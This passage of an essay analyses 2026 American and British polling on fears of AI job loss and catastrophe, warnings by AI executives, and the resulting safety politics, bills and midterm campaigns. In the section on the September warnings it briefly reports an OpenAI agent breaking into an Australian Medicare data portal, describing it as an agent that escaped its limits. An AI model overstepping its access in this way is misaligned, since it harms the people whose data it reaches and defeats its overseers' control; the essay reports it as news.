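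| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Newcomers may also rely more on a speaker's credentials, and Soares was speaking at Harvard and had written a book on the subject. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people and may mean nothing.

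The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose six points. This difference is largely due to people answering in ranges. The middle answer moved up one range, which in the middle of the scale is a 20-point increase. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, an increase of about seven people.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its average estimate was three times the 16% average that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though those researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would go unhindered. People who spend an evening at a talk about human extinction are presumably more open to the idea than the average voter. Some may also have felt after the talk that a higher number was the expected answer, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no control group that heard a talk on something else, and 40 people answered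 only the first survey. If those 40 were unconvinced, the results from the remaining 89 overstate how persuasive the event was. Soares is also one of the study's two authors.

It is still believable that an hour of argument made some interested newcomers more afraid of catastrophe, at least until they left. The survey didn't ask about jobs, so it can't show whether their fear of job loss changed. It also can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker, because everyone heard the same person.

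### Before and after 12 September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 reached a much larger audience, so that month may be a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, researchers compare people who experienced an event the researchers didn't arrange with similar people who didn't experience it. Here they would compare Americans polled before the warnings with Americans polled after them. The comparison works only if pollsters ask the same question of the same kind of sample both times and nothing else important changes in between.

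Most of the well-known polls fail the first requirement, which is comparable results from before and after a warning. Public First interviewed people for Politico on 13–15 September, immediately after Amodei's essay, but that poll has no earlier results for comparison. Jain reported results from late May and early June, before the essay, but they came from a different question and covered only registered voters. The CBS News poll later in September found that Americans were worried about jobs and wanted slower development, but a single poll can't show whether either view had changed.

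In March, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% thought it was developing too fast. The March question was about surprise and the October question was about approval, so the 13-point difference doesn't show a jump after the warnings. A person who always expected AI to move quickly could think it is moving too fast without being surprised.

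Quinnipiac did ask one question on both sides of the event, which was whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Quinnipiac conducted its March poll on 19–23 March. It published the September results on the 30th, in a release that opened by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so interviewing presumably continued after at least some of those warnings. The share expecting more harm fell by two points between the polls, which could easily be chance. Yet people do change their answers to this question, which had shifted by 11 points in the year before March. Whatever soured Americans on AI in 2025 affected these answers much more than anything that happened between March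 and September 2026.

This comparison rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change was between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. If only 40% of adults had heard the warnings, a rise of three points among all adults would mean a rise of about seven points among those who had heard them. Persuading seven in every 100 listeners would be a considerable success, but the two polls could have failed to detect it.

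The question also fits the warnings poorly, because it is about daily life and Amodei and Coxon were talking about disaster. A woman who uses AI to plan her meals could decide in September that it might kill everyone by 2030 and still say that it does more good than harm in her day-to-day life. Quinnipiac's survival question would have been a much better test, but there is no earlier result to compare with September's.

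Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to famous people's warnings, because incidents involving AI systems were also in the news. For example, Information Age later reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. Hearing about an agent that has escaped its limits may be more alarming than hearing Amodei predict that others will. The warnings and the incidents also reinforced each other, since journalists could use each to explain the other. The lack of change in answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life suggests that neither had a large effect on those answers, unless good experiences with AI offset both. Their separate effects on fear of catastrophe can't be distinguished.

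A survey already running when the essay appeared could have given a better measure of its effect, but Politico's poll missed the publication by a day. Pollsters could have compared people interviewed on 10 and 11 September with people who answered the same questions on 13 and 14 September. Six months of other news wouldn't have affected that comparison, but Coxon had already resigned by then, and people who answer a pollster early may differ from those who answer late.

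Republicans and Democrats might also have reacted differently, because President Trump, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), pushed back against the slowdown. This gave his supporters a source cue in the other direction. But in Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters, a small gap by the standards of American politics. The same share of each group was almost certain that it would, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The interviews ended three days after the essay, which may have been too soon for Trump's reaction to matter.

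### Warnings as advertising

Many critics suspect that when company heads warn about extinction, they are advertising. Serazio (2026) makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been considering enormous share offerings. To justify these sums, the companies need people to believe that the technology is very powerful, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. Serazio adds that if AI can do that, it can surely also do routine office work such as answering emails.

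Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the danger may be real and that a warning can help sell the product whether or not the speaker intends it to. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so his argument is hard to refute by pointing to the speaker's sincerity. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he may have been honest while still making Anthropic's products sound impressive.

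Most Americans don't seem to share the suspicion. Landymore reports that only 26% of adults in Politico's poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. This is surprising because Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in those leaders. If both figures held for the same public, at least 48% (74% minus 26%) would distrust the leaders without dismissing their warnings as marketing. Some of them may have no opinion, and others may suspect a different motive, such as wanting rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

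People can also sensibly believe someone they distrust when he argues against his own interests. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in the 1960s by having students read arguments attributed to a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts had too much power, but was very persuasive when he said they needed more. An AI executive who asks for a slowdown is in a similar position if listeners believe it would hurt his interests.

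A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is about to become extremely dangerous. She hears an executive say that it is, and asks herself how likely he would be to say so in each case:

- If she thinks warnings are good for business, she might expect one 60% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. The warning should raise her estimate only from 10% to about 14%.
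- If she thinks warnings are costly, she might expect one 30% of the time if the danger is real and only 3% of the time if it isn't. The same words should then raise her estimate to about 53%.

In either case, the weight she gives the executive's warning should depend on whether he would have kept quiet if there were no danger, even if she doesn't like or trust him.

Some of the September warnings came with commitments that seemed to require real sacrifice. ABC News reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, including badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. These actions are more convincing than an essay, because a company that was only advertising would have less reason to take them. But a slowdown could also suit the leading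 companies, because if every laboratory agreed to improve its models more slowly, each could spend less without losing its position.

Distrust of AI companies may weaken warnings about extinction while strengthening fear of job loss. Most people can't check the technical judgement that AI will escape human control, so to believe it they have to trust the expert's honesty. They can believe an executive's prediction that AI will replace office workers without trusting him, because he sells AI to the employers who would replace those workers.

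Amodei's 2025 forecast is also much easier to see as advertising than his 2026 essay. An employer who hears that software could do half of all entry-level office work sees a way to cut the wage bill. Employees may lose their jobs, but they aren't the ones buying the software. A warning of extinction is a weaker sales pitch because the employer would die along with the employees. Sceptics should therefore be more suspicious of an executive's predictions about jobs than of his predictions about extinction, although critics have more often called the extinction predictions marketing.

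By the end of November Amodei was emphasising choice as well as danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the size of the risk depends on the people who build and govern it. Research on frightening messages in general suggests that they work better when the audience also learns what it can do about the danger. But most of Amodei's advice was for companies and governments, and other prominent people gave different advice. Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project that companies should pause as soon as possible. A listener who trusts both men about the danger would get no clear guidance on what should be done about it.

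Neither the September polls nor the Harvard survey can show how much it matters who gives a warning, because nobody varied the source. A researcher could test this by showing randomly assigned groups the same paragraph, attributed to Hinton, Amodei, a famous singer or an unnamed writer. With 1,000 people in each group, the study would need 4,000. Testing two paragraphs, one about jobs and one about losing control, would double the sample to 8,000, but asking everyone about both dangers would then show whether a warning about one affects fear of the other. The researcher should also ask again a month later, because by then the opinions of Hovland and Weiss's students no longer depended on whether what they read had been attributed to Oppenheimer or *Pravda*.

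## What this means for the politics of safety policy

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving trucks filling the interstate, seems to have both fears. In an Associated Press interview carried in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he calls job loss his main concern about AI but also brings up *Terminator*. He doesn't see what he can do to control any of it.

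A politician who wanted to reassure a truck driver worried about both job loss and AI catastrophe would need at least two policies. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop a freight company from buying self-driving trucks, which don't need to be superintelligent. A retraining grant might help the driver find other work, but it wouldn't help keep AI under human control.

### What each fear asks of government

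Proposals to deal with job loss include retraining, income support, guaranteed jobs and limits on automation. Proposals to prevent a catastrophe include safety standards, outside testing, and slowing or halting AI development. Only a slowdown or a halt would do much about both dangers.

| Policy | Effect on job loss | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps if there are other jobs to train for | None |
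| Income support | Replaces the pay but not the work | Small, unless unrest is the main danger |
| Guaranteed jobs | Replaces the pay and some kind of work | Small, unless unrest is the main danger |
| Bans on automating particular jobs | Protects those jobs | Small |
| Safety standards and outside testing | None if the software works as intended | Lowers it if the tests can detect the danger |
| Slower development of new models | Gives workers more time to adapt | Gives researchers more time to make AI safe |
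| Halt to more powerful models | Prevents new kinds of automation, but existing AI keeps spreading | Lowers it for as long as everyone complies |

Some of these entries depend on how a catastrophe would happen. Anjali, the nurse who expects layoffs to end in riots and war, would count an income guarantee as a safety policy. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right that governments look after people partly because they need people's work, bans on automation would also help humans stay in control. But interviewees rarely describe either path to catastrophe, so a politician can't assume that voters who want their jobs protected will also see job protection as a defense against catastrophe.

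A slowdown in AI development would help workers less than the table might suggest, even though it seems a natural shared goal for people worried about job loss and people worried about catastrophe. Suppose existing AI could do 40% of an insurance company's office work, but the company uses it for only 10%. Even if every laboratory stopped improving its models, the company could still automate another 30%. A slowdown would mainly protect people whose work AI can't yet do.

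Money also relieves only part of economic fear. In the four-country survey that Jacobs reports, 26% of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits, while a third valued it mainly for its purpose, 23% for the company and 17% for the status. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but wouldn't make up for everything they had lost.

### Support for a halt depends on the alternative

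Respondents to the AP-NORC poll rated the importance of both keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, and about 8 in 10 considered each goal highly important. If each share was exactly 80%, at least 60% of adults rated both goals that highly. A majority therefore seems to want both already, whether or not people see a connection between the dangers. But these are goals rather than policies, and goals are easy to support when no trade-offs are mentioned.

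In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll named slower development as a downside of independent safety standards, and 86% of people supported the standards while only 9% opposed them. Quinnipiac also gave people four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News also reported that month that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

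The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules for AI, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. "Guardrails" meant compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models, and a "ban" meant making more powerful systems illegal until research had shown they would be safe. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

| Policy voters chose | All | Democrats | Republicans |
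|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails over no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Ban over no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |
| Ban over guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% |
| Compulsory safety review over voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |

A campaigner could accurately say that 63% of voters would choose a ban, and an industry lobbyist that only 21% would. At most a third of the voters who would accept a ban prefer it to guardrails. The guardrails also sounded unusually good because the question described them as preventing AI from evading human control, which no law can yet guarantee.

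Polls on remedies for job loss tend to be vaguer. Jain reports that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear, although they oppose banning automation in most industries. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, pointed out that support for a basic income depends on whether people imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000. Paying roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $4 trillion a year at the lower amount and $13.5 trillion at the higher, compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion. People who say they support a basic income may therefore have very different policies in mind.

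Voters seem to have clearer views on safety rules than on how to deal with mass unemployment, even though they find job loss much easier to imagine. This may be because safety standards already exist for cars, drugs and aircraft, so people know roughly what to expect from such rules.

### Two parties without a clear advantage

Fear that AI will end humanity used to be about equally common among liberals and conservatives, but it has since grown among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Liberals may have come to associate AI with President Trump or with billionaires they dislike for other reasons, but the poll results don't show which explanation is right.

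The parties may be moving apart on the pace of AI as well. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Between the two polls, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and his supporters may have followed him. But the two pollsters asked slightly different questions of different samples, which could account for some of the change.

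Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that protecting workers was highly important. They disagreed more about other goals. Fortune reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say so about limiting environmental harm. A Republican who wants to protect truck drivers might still oppose slowing AI development because he thinks China would get ahead.

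The description of a policy can also change which party likes it more. When AIPI asked about government testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour. With only about 350 voters from each party, that gap could be due to chance. Democrats were 17 points more supportive of banning more powerful AI, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. The Republican lead on testing fits the earlier message test, in which warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters.

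Few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it. Each party could still win over voters who worry about AI. But if one party makes AI safety its cause, the other party's supporters may turn against safety policy, as many American conservatives did with climate policy.

### Whether to lead with jobs or extinction

People who want laws against AI catastrophe disagree about how to win public support for them. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use worries about jobs and children to make AI matter to voters, then use the public pressure to pass laws that also reduce the larger risks. In the research they draw on, politicians have to respond to issues the public ranks highly, while officials and interest groups mostly decide the rest, and AI companies have plenty of lobbyists. Years of warnings about extinction haven't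 made AI a higher priority for the public, but messages about jobs and children did best in the team's test.

The last step has the least evidence, because the test didn't measure whether people who respond to a message about layoffs later support a law on testing AI models.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar case, citing the movement's failure to attract ordinary people. In March 2026, protesters marched to Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men, and some carried signs only insiders would understand. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

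Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees all of these as symptoms of a few investors and executives having enormous power and answering to nobody. On this view, the same people are responsible for both job loss and the risk of extinction, whether or not one leads to the other. This view may appeal to much of the public, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but it would do little to persuade someone who trusts them.

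Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the most useful safety policies change with the technology, while movements need simple, fixed demands. A movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would soon have had an unworkable demand. Voters can see whether layoffs have stopped, but not whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht therefore expects a broad movement to drift toward more popular causes, and politicians to satisfy it with AI laws that do little for safety.

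He also worries that people could dismiss campaigns as manufactured if wealthy donors concerned about AI safety organise them. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht believes public opposition to the ban was influential because it was plainly genuine, and that supporters of the ban could have dismissed it if such donors had organised it. He would rather have separate groups represent particular constituencies, such as workers, artists or young people, on issues they already care about.

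Other people want to persuade the public by talking about extinction itself. They think preventing it would take drastic measures, such as an international halt to AI development or strict limits on who can own advanced computer chips. Hardly any legislator would vote for such measures to save office jobs. These advocates believe people must understand the risk of extinction before they'll accept such measures, so they consider time spent discussing layoffs wasted.

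A safety campaign that leads with job loss could also look like a bait and switch. A union might join to protect its members' jobs, then learn that the organisers would accept mass layoffs as long as AI stayed under control. The union would have good reason to feel cheated and would probably be harder to recruit again.

Supporters of the broader approach reply that the narrow one isn't working. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction from AI, told Transformer that people taking the narrow approach are "not getting anywhere". He wants to reach people through their worries about children and data centres, which he calls "side roads". McCoy adds that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that whoever organises voters will influence what they contain.

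Talking openly about extinction has risks. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about the existential risks of AI. PauseAI, an activist group whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. One case can't show that warnings cause violence, but a frightened person with no political outlet is a problem for any campaign that warns of extinction.

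The message tests can't settle this dispute, because they don't measure what new recruits do next. Suppose a jobs campaign recruits 1,000 people and an extinction campaign recruits 200. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second go on to support a law on AI testing, the extinction campaign gains the law more supporters (120 against 100). If 20% of the first group do so instead, the jobs campaign gains it more (200 against 120). Nobody seems to have measured these percentages.

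Campaigners could avoid deceiving anyone by naming both job loss and catastrophe from the start and asking for a separate remedy for each. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that mentioning catastrophe wouldn't make people dismiss the nearer harms, although they didn't test a combined message. Such a message might still be less persuasive than one about jobs alone.

Both sides may also exaggerate how much the choice of message matters. A labour department can pay for retraining while a separate agency tests AI models, just as governments already run unemployment offices and inspect aircraft. Brauner and Chan also argue for dealing with present and future harms together, and the large majorities for both goals suggest that voters wouldn't object. But institutions need laws and budgets, and someone still has to persuade legislators, who have limited time, to act.

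### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Much of the public anger over AI in 2026 was about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI systems, rather than jobs or extinction. Neighbours often object to their noise and their use of water and electricity. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping them in important races.

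AI companies and their investors had tried to elect friendlier politicians through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By late October, the companies and investors were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Most of the Republicans they backed lost, including in South Carolina, where they had made their largest bet of the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, an opposing group (not the London polling firm), calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

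*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. If every race had been a coin toss, they would have lost nine or more about 7% of the time. A national swing toward Democrats makes losses by Republican candidates even less surprising. The results show that the industries' money wasn't enough to elect these candidates, but not that voters rejected them because of AI.

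Some people worried about different dangers worked together. In October, the AI safety group Guardrails Action and several progressive groups set out their demands for candidates, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). In their letter, they threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who didn't commit to safety regulation.

Threats like this can backfire. In *the flood*, Leicht fears that politicians will stop exploring new positions on AI if they expect a scolding and an attack ad. He also thinks the safety movement has committed too much to a single political strategy because it has so few established organisations. When Anthropic wanted to fund a political group, it had only a handful to choose from.

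Unions would be the obvious partners for anyone hoping to turn economic fear into support for safety policy, but they disagree among themselves. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centres have been a vital source of work for electricians, carpenters and plumbers. Without data centres, private spending on non-residential construction would have fallen by nearly 8% in the year to June. An electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices to build data centres, and construction unions have fought state and national proposals to stop or delay their construction.

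Other unions have their own reasons to cooperate with the industry. The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to halt data centre construction nationally, but her union doesn't support the halt. However, the president of an office workers' union, whose members are more likely to lose work to AI than to gain it, argued in September that all unions should oppose data centres.

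So workers who fear for their jobs can disagree about data centres. An office worker may want fewer of them, while an electrician may want more.

### Different bills for different fears

The Great American AI Act tested whether people who fear job loss and people who fear catastrophe would support each other in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 4 June. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

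The draft would have given people worried about catastrophe something they wanted, but hurt people who relied on state laws for protection against present harms. If safety groups had accepted the deal, unions would have had a good reason to distrust them. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Tech Times lists unions and consumer advocates among the draft's critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

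Both camps therefore had critics of the same bill. This avoided a split but wasn't an alliance. Two groups can oppose a draft for different reasons much more easily than they can agree on a replacement.

Two proposals from September show how separate the remedies for job loss and catastrophe can be. On the 23rd, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). They emphasised catastrophe, and the headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people".

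A day later, Senator Mark Kelly's office published endorsements of his own bill, the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would tax technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. The first seven supporters listed include the leaders of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, a civil rights leader and several former economic officials. None of them mentions extinction or losing control of AI. Theusch would need both bills, which don't depend on each other.

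Sanders connects the causes more than most politicians do. Besides the bills on data centres and superintelligence, he met Nate Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky at their institute in February. Before the midterms, he said of superintelligence, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But Wu describes the superintelligence bill as a push by progressive Democrats. Sanders may bring worried workers into the safety movement while making it less attractive to Republicans.

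Congress was unlikely to pass anything so ambitious that autumn. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. This is what we would expect if Leicht is right, since electricity bills are easier to see than the risk of extinction. It could also just mean that modest measures are easier to pass than radical ones.

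After the election, supporters of AI used jobs as an argument too. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) says the bill would speed up data centre construction and override some local and state powers in return for "token" protections for electricity customers. The institute opposes the bill and calls it a bailout of the AI industry. A campaign that has taught voters to judge AI policy by its effect on jobs may struggle to explain why they should reject a bill that promises more jobs.

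### The British and European experience

British campaigners have tried both approaches, and neither has produced a general AI law. The British evidence comes mainly from *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety. It describes a trial by the Social Change Lab, a research group, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. The researchers scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These are index scores, not percentages of people willing to act.

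Extinction came last, as in the American message test, but jobs did much worse than they had there. Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes didn't include the environment, which may be part of the reason jobs came first in their test. The strength of local American campaigns against data centres also suggests that environmental harm would have done well if it had been tested. Campaigners who choose the message that tests best could end up talking about water and electricity, which have even less to do with losing control of AI than jobs do.

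The warning about extinction has worked better on British politicians than on the public. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly. PauseAI's biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people. The government's AI bill has stalled despite the parliamentarians' support, and even though 89% of Britons want an independent regulator with real powers. Parliamentarians risk little by signing a statement, but passing a law takes ministers' time and may annoy companies they want to attract.

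Leading with jobs may also be less effective in countries that protect workers better, because someone who expects a long notice period and decent unemployment pay has less to fear from automation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Union survey in which more than 60% of people viewed robots and AI at work positively, although 84% wanted the technology managed carefully. They note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe than in the United States.

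The best British precedent for starting with a nearer harm is children's online safety. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father drew attention to the material Instagram had shown her. The resulting campaign helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content that first caused the outcry. The essay argues that AI laws could grow from a narrow beginning in the same way. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots, after people used one to make fake intimate images, but the change doesn't address the loss of human control over AI.
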